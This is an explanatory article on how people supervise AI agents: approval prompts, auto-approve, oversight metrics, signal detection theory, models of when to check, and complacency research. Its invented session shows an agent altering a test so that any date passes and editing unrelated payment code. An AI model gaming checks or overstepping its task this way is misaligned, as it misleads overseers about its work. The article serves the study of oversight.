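# How people supervise AI agents: how often they check, when they step in, how long they take, and which errors they catch

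## What a supervisor of an AI agent does and what can be measured

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal set by a person. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages or operates a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which gives an answer and leaves the person to act on it, an agent acts by itself, often over dozens of steps, any of which can go wrong. The supervisor, often the user, is the person who is responsible for checking the agent's work and can stop or correct it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents ask their users for permission in the middle of a task, so the person who wants the job finished also has to judge whether each step is safe.

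### Checking before, during and after

An agent's software can pause before an action and show an approval prompt, where the supervisor approves or refuses the action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this mechanism in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined. Approval prompts let the supervisor stop a bad action before it does damage, but answering them is laborious. They report that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command and call to an outside service.

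Many people therefore turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking first. Software can also do the checking. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have by default sent each action to an automated classifier instead of a person on several subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), manual approval returns once the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

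A supervisor can watch the agent's actions on screen as it works and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats this as an alternative to approving each action, since people who approve every step rarely have reason to interrupt later. Few interruptions can therefore mean that the supervisor neglected to watch, or that they had already checked every action when asked to approve it.

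After the agent finishes, the supervisor can review the result, and how many errors they catch depends on what they look at. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes a biology laboratory that tested an agent on fruit fly data. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off, by computing averages for each fly and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the final numbers fell within the permitted tolerance, and the scientists at first counted the run as a success. They found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

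Passi and Singh also describe steering, which happens before the run: the supervisor limits the folders an agent may open, caps its computing time and reviews its plan. Steering partly determines how many decisions reach the supervisor, so it affects the rates defined below.

### One session and its log

The session in this table is invented. The event names come from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, except for the interruption, which is described in plain words. An action is one use of a tool. A turn starts with an instruction and lasts until the agent stops.

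| Turn | What happens | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A developer asks the agent to repair a booking program that fails a test of its dates | `user_prompt` |
| 1 | Actions 1 and 2: the agent reads the test file and the date code | Two `tool_decision` events (accept, source `config`), two `tool_result` events |
| 1 | Action 3: it asks to edit the date code; the developer approves after 12 seconds | `tool_decision` (accept, `user_temporary`), `tool_result` |
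| 1 | Action 4: it asks to run the tests; approved after 4 seconds | The same |
| 1 | Action 5: it asks to delete a folder that other tests need; the developer refuses after 20 seconds | `tool_decision` (reject, `user_reject`), no result |
| 2 | The developer lets edits go ahead without prompts and tells the agent to keep the folder | `permission_mode_changed`, `user_prompt` |
| 2 | Action 6: it edits the date code again | `tool_decision` (accept, `config`), `tool_result` |
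| 2 | Action 7: it edits the unrelated payment code; the developer notices and interrupts | The same, then an interruption |
| 3 | The developer tells it to undo that edit and finish | `user_prompt` |
| 3 | Action 8: it restores the payment code | `tool_decision` (accept, `config`), `tool_result` |
| 3 | Action 9: it alters the test so that any date passes | The same |
| 3 | Action 10: it asks to run the tests; approved after 4 seconds, and they pass | `tool_decision` (accept, `user_temporary`), `tool_result` |
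| End | In a separate editor, the developer reads 30 of the 40 changed lines of date code, skips the test file and accepts the work | Nothing |

The source `config` means that the decision came from settings or rules and no person saw a prompt. If a supervisor chooses "don't ask again", the log of an interactive session records that choice as `user_permanent` and every later action under the rule as `config`. The waiting times come from a separate trace, which is off unless an administrator turns it on. Anthropic logs accept and reject decisions in the same form for its Cowork agent, which is not a programming tool.

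### The measures

Each measure below is a fraction, and disputes about what a figure means are often disputes about the denominator.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate | Actions or outputs that a person inspects | All actions or outputs, or a unit of time | 5 of 10 actions; 1 of 2 changed files |
| Inspection depth | Relevant evidence examined in one inspection | All the evidence relevant to that item | 30 of 40 lines |
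| Intervention rate | Refusals, interruptions, corrections and takeovers | Actions, turns or sessions | 2 in 10 actions |
| Approval rate | Prompts approved | Prompts shown | 3 of 4 |
| Decision latency (mean) | Total time from prompt to decision | Number of decisions | 40 seconds over 4 decisions: 10 seconds |
| Detection rate | Real errors that the supervisor catches | All real errors | 2 of 3 |
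| False-alarm rate | Sound actions refused or stopped | All sound actions | 0 of 7 |

The log alone would give a sampling rate of four in ten, because it doesn't record that the developer saw the payment edit on the screen rather than at a prompt. An analyst who counted every `accept` would also overstate approval, because nine of the ten decisions carry that label but a person made only three of those nine.

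Inspection depth is harder to measure because someone has to decide which evidence is relevant. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents had to name the two cities, among the birthplaces of US presidents, that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to produce the two names. A supervisor who reads only those names has inspected the output, but the inspection depth is close to zero.

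Decision latency starts when the prompt appears, so it includes any time before the supervisor reads the prompt. A supervisor who takes twenty seconds to answer the deletion prompt may have thought for all twenty, or read e-mail for eighteen and thought for two.

The detection rate is the share of errors that the supervisor inspects, multiplied by the share of those inspected errors that they recognise. The developer in the example inspected two of the three errors and recognised both, which gives 2/3 × 2/2, or 2/3. They missed the altered test because they didn't open it. A second developer who opened all three and recognised two would have the same detection rate. Checking more often would help only the first developer, because the second already inspects every error.

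The intervention rate depends on whether it is calculated per action, per turn or per session. The example contains two interventions, the refusal and the interruption. The agent took ten actions, so the rate per action is 20%. Two of the three turns contain an intervention, so the rate per turn is 67%. The only session contains at least one, so the rate per session is 100%. If the agent had split the same work into twenty smaller actions, the rate per action would have halved even though the developer behaved the same way.

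Published figures use different units. Anthropic's study of autonomy reports interruptions per turn, full auto-approval per session and human involvement per tool call. Converting between these requires knowing how many actions are in a turn and how many turns are in a session. Anthropic cannot reliably link requests into sessions for agents that customers build on its models, so it can measure those agents only per tool call. A sample of tool calls also gives more weight to long jobs than a sample of jobs would.

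### Telling harmful actions from sound ones

A detection rate alone is easy to inflate, because a supervisor who refuses everything catches every error but makes the agent useless. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for people who oversee AI. It sorts every decision on an approval prompt into one of four cells. The counts are invented and describe one supervisor's answers to 200 prompts.

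| | Supervisor refuses | Supervisor approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** (20) | Hit: 16 | Miss: 4 |
| **Sound action** (180) | False alarm: 18 | Correct approval: 162 |

The hit rate (also called the detection rate) is 16/20, or 0.80. The false-alarm rate is 18/180, or 0.10. The base rate, the share of actions that are harmful, is 20/200, or 10%.

The theory assumes that each action leaves the supervisor with an impression of danger, stronger on average for harmful actions but variable for both kinds. Plotted, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. The supervisor refuses whatever exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in units of their spread, and the criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

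d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) = 0. For the supervisor in the table, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.10) = −1.28, so d' = 2.12 and c = 0.22.

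A second invented supervisor faces the same 200 prompts and refuses 10 of the harmful actions and 3 of the sound ones. The hit rate falls to 0.50 and the false-alarm rate to 0.017, which gives d' = 2.13 and c = 1.06. The two supervisors tell good actions from bad equally well, but the second misses more than twice as many harmful actions because they are less willing to refuse. Yet the second is right on 187 of the 200 prompts, compared with 178 for the first and 180 for someone who approved everything unread. When errors are rare, the share of correct decisions tends to be higher for supervisors who refuse less.

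The right remedy for missed errors depends on whether the supervisor's sensitivity or criterion has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has moved. Measures designed to restore their sensitivity would fail in that case.

The best criterion for refusing an action depends on the base rate of harmful actions and the loss from each kind of mistake. If correct decisions carry no reward of their own, the supervisor should refuse when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a sound one. Here β is the ratio of sound to harmful actions, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm (refusing a sound action) and divided by the loss from a miss (approving a harmful one). Suppose the loss from a miss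 is fifty times the loss from a false alarm. At a base rate of 10%, β is 9/50, or 0.18, and the supervisor should refuse even on weak suspicion. At a base rate of 1%, β is 99/50, or about 2, and the supervisor should refuse only if the impression is about twice as likely to come from a harmful action as from a sound one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance on AI as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

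An approval rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the base rate of harmful prompts. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful, a faultless supervisor would approve 99% of all prompts, slightly more than the 97% that Anthropic reports for users of Claude Code.

Studies differ in which response they count as "yes", so anyone comparing them has to check. Refusal counts as "yes" here, as in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to language models that oversee other systems. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. Switching between these conventions leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c. Some papers also omit the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses its sign too. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) follows standard usage in calling a positive c conservative,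 but when "yes" means "refuse", a "conservative" supervisor lets most things through.

The method has limits that matter particularly for agents. The test must include both harmful and harmless actions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a memory test with 25 faces, all of which the person has seen before. Someone who answers yes every time scores 100%, even if they remember none of them. A test of supervisors that contained only dangerous commands would have the same flaw. Harmful actions are also few, so observed rates of exactly 0 or 1 are common, and z is infinite at those values. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of harmful actions and to the number of harmless ones, so 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 0.976. In addition, d' is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal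 and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that this cannot be tested with yes-or-no decisions alone. Finally, a refusal doesn't prove that the supervisor saw the problem, so *Beyond Accuracy* separately records whether the overseer's stated reason names the rule that the work broke.

### What the log leaves out

A program could compute the approval rate, the number of refusals and the waiting times from the log and trace of the invented session, and it could do the same for a million developers. It could not compute the detection rate, because the log doesn't show whether an accepted edit was sound. The log records the faulty edit in action 9 as accepted and followed by a successful test run, just as it would record a sound one. By default, Claude Code also omits the text of instructions and the details of commands from the exported record, so even an expert could not tell from it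 whether a deleted folder was needed.

Filling in the missing column of the two-by-two table requires knowing which actions were harmful. Someone must either re-examine the work independently or plant known errors in it, and both are expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes the same dilemma for regulators, who can choose simple checklists that may be ineffective or empirical tests that take a great deal of time and money. Yet the law is concerned with what the expensive methods measure. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Recording what supervisors opened, refused and interrupted, and how long they took, is cheap, but how far such records show whether supervisors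 catch the errors is an open question.

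## How often a supervisor should check: models of the best sampling rate

The developer in the invented session inspected five of the agent's ten actions. Whether five was too few depends on how often the agent errs, how much harm an error does and how long each check takes. Researchers have derived standards for the sampling rate from how fast the monitored process changes, from the risk of leaving it unwatched, from the burden of each check and from the total time a job takes.

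### Dials that move at different speeds

The oldest of these standards comes from research on aircraft instruments. In the early 1960s John Senders sat five students in front of four dials with randomly moving pointers and told them to press a key whenever a pointer crossed a set limit. They did this for an hour a day over 30 days while a camera filmed their eyes.

Senders used the sampling theorem from communication theory to predict how often observers would look at each pointer. To reconstruct a wave from readings, an observer needs at least two per cycle, because a slower wave would fit fewer readings just as well. The bandwidth of a signal, W, is the frequency of its fastest component in cycles per second (Hz), and the minimum of 2W readings per second is the Nyquist rate. An observer must therefore look at a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.5 Hz at least once every second, and at one with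 a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz at least once every ten seconds.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the students came close to the Nyquist rate of 2W, looking at each of four dials about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second. This supported Senders's claim that people look at each dial in proportion to how fast it changes. His later experiments with six dials gave a much flatter line, 0.18 + 0.61W. On that line, people looked at the slowest dial (0.03 Hz) about three times as often as the Nyquist rate requires, and at the fastest (0.48 Hz) about half as often. Senders suggested that people forgot where the slow pointers stood and so went back to them. He also suggested that they read a pointer's speed along with its position, which would halve the required rate to W. Eisma and colleagues note that this second suggestion cannot explain why the slopes for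 four and six dials were so different.

Eisma and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second. On average, they found almost the same line as Senders. But they also recorded the pointers, and found that the students looked at dials in response to what the pointers were doing rather than at a fixed rhythm for each dial. The students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial whose pointer was near the limit as at one whose pointer was 45 degrees away. They were also drawn to a fast-moving pointer, even on a dial that usually moved slowly. The slope also depended on the layout of the dials. It was 1.00W in the arrangement that required the least eye movement, with the fastest dials in the middle, and 0.44W in the one that required the most.

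The Delft students had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial, whereas Senders's participants had trained for at least ten hours. The Delft students probably relied more on what they could see in the moment, including movement at the edge of their vision, than on any learned rate. A supervisor reading an AI agent's text log gets no such cue unless the software highlights something. Although the Delft students looked at the dials sensibly, they pressed the key within half a second of a crossing only about half the time.

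### Risk and the price of a look

Sampling at the Nyquist rate lets an observer reconstruct a pointer's whole movement, but Senders's students only had to notice when a pointer crossed a limit. Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, point out that this task calls for a different strategy, in which the time of the next look depends on the last reading. The closer the pointer was to the limit, the sooner the observer should look again.

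Jaime Carbonell's queueing model adds the cost of missing something. Instruments queue for the pilot's attention. For each instrument, P is the probability that it has passed its danger limit since the last look, which grows as time passes, and C is the cost if it has. The pilot looks next at the instrument with the highest value of

C × P / (1 − P)

Dividing by 1 − P makes the value rise steeply as P approaches 1, so even an unimportant instrument eventually gets checked. The same rule could apply to someone supervising two agents. Suppose one agent drafts documents, has a 50% chance of having gone wrong since the last check, and would do 1 unit of damage. Its value is 1 × 0.5/0.5, or 1. The other can change a customer database, has a 3% chance of having gone wrong, and would do 50 units of damage. Its value is 50 × 0.03/0.97, or about 1.5, so the supervisor should check the database agent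 first, even though the drafting agent is far more likely to have erred.

Senders and colleagues tested the model on three pilots in a flight simulator, using costs based on the pilots' answers to a questionnaire. The model accounted for more than 95% of the variation in how the pilots divided their looks among the instruments and did consistently better than the Nyquist model, but it needed some tuning to each pilot and phase of flight. The close fit shows only that the pilots' looks were consistent with their own view of the costs, so a pilot whose view was mistaken could fit the model just as well.

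Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) models a supervisor who incurs a penalty for each sample but can then use the fresh information to reset the controls. His method, Bayesian preposterior analysis, estimates before each sample how much the information is likely to improve the supervisor's decisions. The best time to wait between samples balances the benefit of sampling less often against the losses from acting on old information.

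A simplified version shows how the balance works. Suppose that a look takes c minutes, that an agent makes λ errors per minute, and that each error wastes k minutes of work for every minute it goes unnoticed. If the supervisor looks every T minutes, the looks cost c/T per minute. Errors cost about λkT/2 per minute, because on average an error goes unnoticed for half an interval. The total is smallest when

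T = √(2c / λk)

If each check takes one minute, the agent makes one error per 100 minutes, and k = 1, the best interval between checks is about 14 minutes. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, the best interval only doubles, to about 28 minutes. Checking twice as often as the best rate, or half as often, raises the total loss only 25% above the minimum.

In laboratory tasks with an explicit price for information, people tend to look too often. In *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose how long to wait between samples, with a penalty for each sample and each inaccuracy. They tended to avoid long intervals even when these were best. In *Costly information sampling* (2019), people doing a pointing task bought less information when its price rose, but almost all still bought more than was optimal. Such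 over-sampling need not be irrational, since someone who thinks a signal is less predictable than it is will want to see it more often. It also differs from the complacency researchers have found in people watching automation that rarely fails.

### Scheduling checks on an AI agent

These models concern processes that run continuously. An AI agent works in steps, and a mistake in an early step can spoil everything built on it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model for this case. They first watched eight people use three commercial or open-source agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Most followed the same sequence:

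1. Confirm: the user compares the current result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if something is wrong, the user goes through the steps from the beginning to find the first bad one.
3. Correct: the user tells the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: the agent repeats the work from that step onward.

The model calculates where the agent should stop for confirmation to minimize the expected time for the whole job. Checking after every step wastes time on confirmations, while checking only at the end risks a long search for errors and a lot of repeated work.

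Suppose that the user has verified the first i steps and will next check after step j. Let c be the time to confirm, d the time to inspect one step during diagnosis and r the time to redo one step. S is the probability that steps i + 1 to j are all correct, and F(m) is the probability that step m is the first wrong one. V(i) is the smallest expected time still needed once the first i steps are verified. If these times are the same for every step, the expected time is

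T(i, j) = c + S × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i)d + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every m from i + 1 to j. The user always pays for the confirmation. If all is well, they continue from step j. If step m is the first wrong one, they inspect m − i steps to find it, wait while the agent redoes j − m + 1 steps, and continue with everything before step m verified. Zhou and colleagues leave out the time spent writing the correction, because the user must correct every error whenever they find it.

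V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all possible next checks. It depends on what happens later in the job, so the calculation starts at the end and works backward, a technique called dynamic programming. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a five-step job whose steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

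When only step 5 is left, the user spends 1 unit confirming it. The step is wrong with probability 0.15, in which case the user spends 1 unit on diagnosis and 1 on the redo, then has to confirm it again. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives V(4) = 1.3/0.85, or about 1.53.

With steps 4 and 5 left, the user can check after each step or only after both. Checking after each takes 3.06 units. Checking only after both takes 1 unit for the confirmation, plus 3 units of diagnosis and redo if either step is wrong, plus whatever remains after that:

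V(3) = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + V(3)) + 0.1275 × (3 + V(4)) = 2.39

The single check is better. The rest of the table comes from working backward in the same way, assuming that a user who returns to the same point chooses the same next check. The best choice in each row is in bold.

| Steps already verified | Check after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.77 | **7.51** | 8.00 | 8.81 | 9.49 |
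| 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.90 | 6.14 |
| 1–2 | | | 3.72 | 3.55 | **3.22** |
| 1–3 | | | | 3.06 | **2.39** |
| 1–4 | | | | | **1.53** |

The user does best by checking after step 2 and again after step 5, for an expected total of 7.51 units. The first check comes early because the first two steps are the least reliable. This matches the schedule that Zhou and colleagues give, if their "state 1" means that step 1 is the first unchecked step. Checking after every step would take 8.96 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.68.

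Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. Almost all the benefit came in tasks with early errors, where the time fell by about 29%. The time fell by about 2% when the error came in the middle of a task and rose by 4.5% when it came late.

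With human participants, Zhou and colleagues compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end. They tested other schedules only in simulations, so the experiment does not show whether the model's timing helped or whether any check partway through would have done as well. The agent was working for 78% of the measured time. A supervisor who does something else during that time loses less when the agent has to redo its work, and in the model a shorter redo time moves the checks farther apart. Each check also interrupts the supervisor's other work, which the model does not count.

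The best schedule depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In the experiment, each step succeeded 87.5% to 93% of the time, so the agent would complete only about a third of the tasks without an error. In a simulated 16-step job, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step when steps succeed 70% of the time or less. When steps succeed 99% of the time, it has only one check, at the end, even though the agent still makes an error in about 15% of such jobs. One check is best in that case because the model counts only time. A supervisor would want to check before any step that could permanently delete a file or send an email to the wrong person, even if such errors were rare. Zhou and colleagues suggest making these checks mandatory, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

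### If inspection misses errors

The model assumes that a user who inspects wrong work always notices that it is wrong. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. Three of these trials were in the cooking game, where people noticed an odd result but could not find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later. The later experiment also made errors easier to spot, because six of each person's seven tasks contained one. Someone who supervises a reliable agent has much less reason to expect an error in any particular task.

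The five-step example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a check during the job reveals an existing error only half the time, the check at the end reveals every error, and a user who missed an error must later search for it from where they began. The best schedule then takes 9.17 units instead of 7.51, while checking only at the end still takes 9.68. The saving from intermediate checks falls by about three quarters, from 2.17 units to 0.52. Halving the detection rate cuts the saving by more than half because the user spends time on every check, including those that miss the error.

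With a single check at the end, there is a 68% chance that something is wrong by then. If that check also finds only half the errors, the user would accept faulty work at least 34% of the time. An earlier check would then add another chance to catch the error, a benefit that a model that counts only time leaves out. How much it helps depends on why the user missed the error. A second look helps someone who was distracted, but it does little for someone who doesn't know what a correct result looks like.

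If reviewers miss too many errors, a team may also be unable to meet a reliability target, however many outputs it checks. Suppose that 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong and a team wants at most 2% of released outputs to be wrong. Reviewers inspect a random sample and fix every error they recognise. If they recognise every error, they must inspect 80% of outputs. If they recognise 90% of errors, they must inspect 89%. If they recognise only half, they cannot reach the target, because 5% of outputs would still be wrong even if they inspected everything.

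Zhou and colleagues also assume that once one step is wrong, every later step counts as wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this assumption. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, so a supervisor who checked early would often have had something to find. However, because the sample includes only failed runs, it leaves out errors that agents noticed and repaired, and each such repair makes an early check less valuable.

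Finally, the model requires a clear difference between right and wrong. When an agent in the first study chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, participants could not easily say whether it had made a mistake. Even when a run clearly fails, it can be hard to tell which step went wrong first. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared their results with human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and in 37 of those runs their results placed the origin of the error earlier than the labels did. The two methods define the key step somewhat differently, but a user who redoes the work from the later step may leave the original error in place.

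### Taking control and giving it back

A supervisor learns about an agent's reliability from what goes wrong during a job, but a schedule fixed in advance assumes that reliability is already known. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor who can let the agent work alone or take over and direct the work with the AI's help. While in charge, the supervisor also decides how much effort to put into checking. Human control is more reliable but costs more, and each handover adds a cost.

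The model rests on the idea that errors come in clusters. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing output of that edit may then mislead it again. Yan and colleagues represent this with a Hawkes process, a model first developed in statistics in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

current error rate = baseline rate + the fading effects of past errors

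Suppose an agent makes 0.2 errors per hour at baseline, and each error raises the rate by 0.8 per hour, an increase that halves every 30 minutes. The rate is 1.0 per hour just after an error, 0.4 an hour later, and 0.25 after two hours. A supervisor might take over right after the error and return control once the rate had fallen most of the way back to baseline. Handovers have drawbacks, so it makes sense to wait until the rate is well below the one that prompted the takeover. Otherwise, control would keep passing back and forth. The full model adjusts the error rates that trigger handovers instead of using fixed cut-offs like these.

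Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help to predict later ones, using records of 163 coding-agent sessions and 950 runs of agents whose tasks had competing goals. In both sets, a model that included the history of errors predicted new ones better than a matched model without it. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and the error labels in the coding sessions are provisional. The result also supports only part of the theory, because the model assumes that checking weakens the link between one error and the next. In simulations with no real human supervisors, a supervision policy learned from this model did better than constant human control, constant autonomy and a learned policy without the error history.

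The supervisor in this model sees each error promptly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that if detection is slow, errors can accumulate before the supervisor takes over, which may make steady supervision more valuable than waiting for a warning. A supervisor who overlooks errors also has trouble deciding whether to return control, because an hour with no observed errors may mean that the agent has recovered or that the supervisor has missed its latest mistakes.

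## When less checking becomes complacency: evidence from older automation

A supervisor who sees no errors for an hour has some reason to check less often, because the best rate of checking falls as errors become rarer. But supervisors can cut back too far, a danger that psychologists studied for decades in pilots and control-room operators before anyone supervised an AI agent.

### What counts as complacency

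Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the consequences of its errors warrant. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued for judging operators against the best possible strategy. They called people complacent if they look less often than that strategy requires, sceptical if they look more often, and "eutactic" if they look as often as it requires.

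In the simplified model given earlier, the best interval between checks doubled from 14 to 28 minutes when the agent became four times as reliable. A supervisor who then checks half as often is not being complacent, but one who checks only once an hour is, and loses about 30% more time than necessary.

Trust is an attitude, whereas complacency is a way of behaving. Trust is justified when someone's expectations of a system match its reliability. But a supervisor who knows exactly how often an agent errs may still not check its work, and one who trusts it far too much may check everything because their employer insists. Complacency also differs from habituation, in which people scrutinize prompts less because they keep seeing the same kind.

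People also miss more the longer they keep watch, even without automation to rely on. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators overlooked submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and the figure rose only slightly after that. Buckley (2016) traces research on lapses of attention to Mackworth's 1948 paper, which called this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's observers had only one thing to look at, so looking too seldom does not explain their misses.

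Monitoring may decline less regularly over time outside the laboratory. Casner and Schooler observed airline pilots doing routine monitoring in the cockpit and found that it did not deteriorate over long watches (*Vigilance impossible*, 2015). But other tasks kept interrupting the pilots, who then missed things they should have noticed, and when nothing interrupted them, their minds often wandered.

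Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of weighing all the available evidence. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on the aircraft. Compared with having no aid, pilots made more correct decisions when an aid gave correct information, but did worse when it gave wrong information, mainly because they followed it even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only reported where the ice was.

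Complacency can lead to automation bias, since someone who never looks at the evidence has only the machine's advice to go on. But a person can also see that the evidence contradicts the machine and side with the machine anyway, in which case more checking would not help.

### Monitoring automation while doing other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented their experiments as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. In a simplified flight simulation, participants kept a drifting target centred, managed the fuel by hand, and oversaw an automated system that monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The automation sometimes missed a fault, and the participant had to notice it and respond.

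Each person did four 30-minute sessions, with 16 faults in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation were much worse at detecting the faults that the automation missed. Overall, they detected about 33% of these faults, compared with about 82% for the people whose automation varied.

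In a second experiment, monitoring was the participants' only task. They detected the failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant. So people could see the failures on the gauges but missed them when other work competed for their attention.

The experiments do not show why variable automation kept people more alert. Perhaps those participants noticed that the system was sometimes poor, so they kept watching it. Also in 1993, May and colleagues found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. But even when it was quite unreliable, and so gave them little reason to stop watching, they caught fewer failures than people who monitored by hand.

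### What a missed failure proves

Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from missed failures. Moray and Inagaki objected to this inference, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Someone with several tasks can look at only one display at a time, so every display goes unwatched for part of the time.
2. The best strategy divides a person's looks according to how fast each display changes, how likely a fault is and how much it would cost. A reliable automated system therefore deserves few looks.
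3. Some faults appear and disappear between two well-timed looks.
4. Even a person who follows the best strategy will therefore miss some faults.
5. So a missed fault is not enough to show complacency. An investigator has to work out how often the person should have looked, and then show that they looked less often.

Suppose a fault stays visible for 10 seconds and the operator's best strategy, given their other tasks, is to look at the gauge every 30 seconds. This operator catches one fault in three, about the same as the constant-reliability groups in 1993. The numbers are invented and the match is a coincidence, but Parasuraman and colleagues recorded detections and not eye movements, so their detection rate cannot rule out that operators checked as often as they should have and still missed most faults. The other group's 82% shows that people could catch more faults, but not that doing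 so was worth the attention it took from the fuel and tracking tasks.

Moray and Inagaki also objected to the moral tone of the word "complacency". They write, in a passage quoted in *Complacency* by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. Accident investigators use the label freely. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that it had examined since 2005. Aerossurance warns that the figure may be high partly because the label is convenient.

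One of the cases was a near miss close to Doncaster in 2015. The workers walked back along the line in the morning while trains were running, and nothing happened, so they did the same after lunch. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance discusses, would ask whether people in such cases misjudged the risk or judged it correctly and accepted it. Better information could help people who misjudged the risk but would do little for those who knowingly accepted it.

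In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson supplied the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. Their model covers a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks and finds the one with the lowest penalty, so an analyst can calculate how far a participant's strategy was from the best one.

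Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which fits the original finding that monitoring was worst in this condition. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. If the automation's good record had made them complacent, they should have moved away from the best strategy as the record grew longer. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring. The participants may have needed time to learn how to divide their attention.

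But whether it is a mistake to check a more reliable system less often depends on the model. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, so checking less is a mistake. In the simplified model, the best strategy depends on the error rate, so checking less is a sensible adjustment. Anyone who accuses a supervisor of complacency needs to state the costs and error rates they are assuming.

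### Counting what operators check

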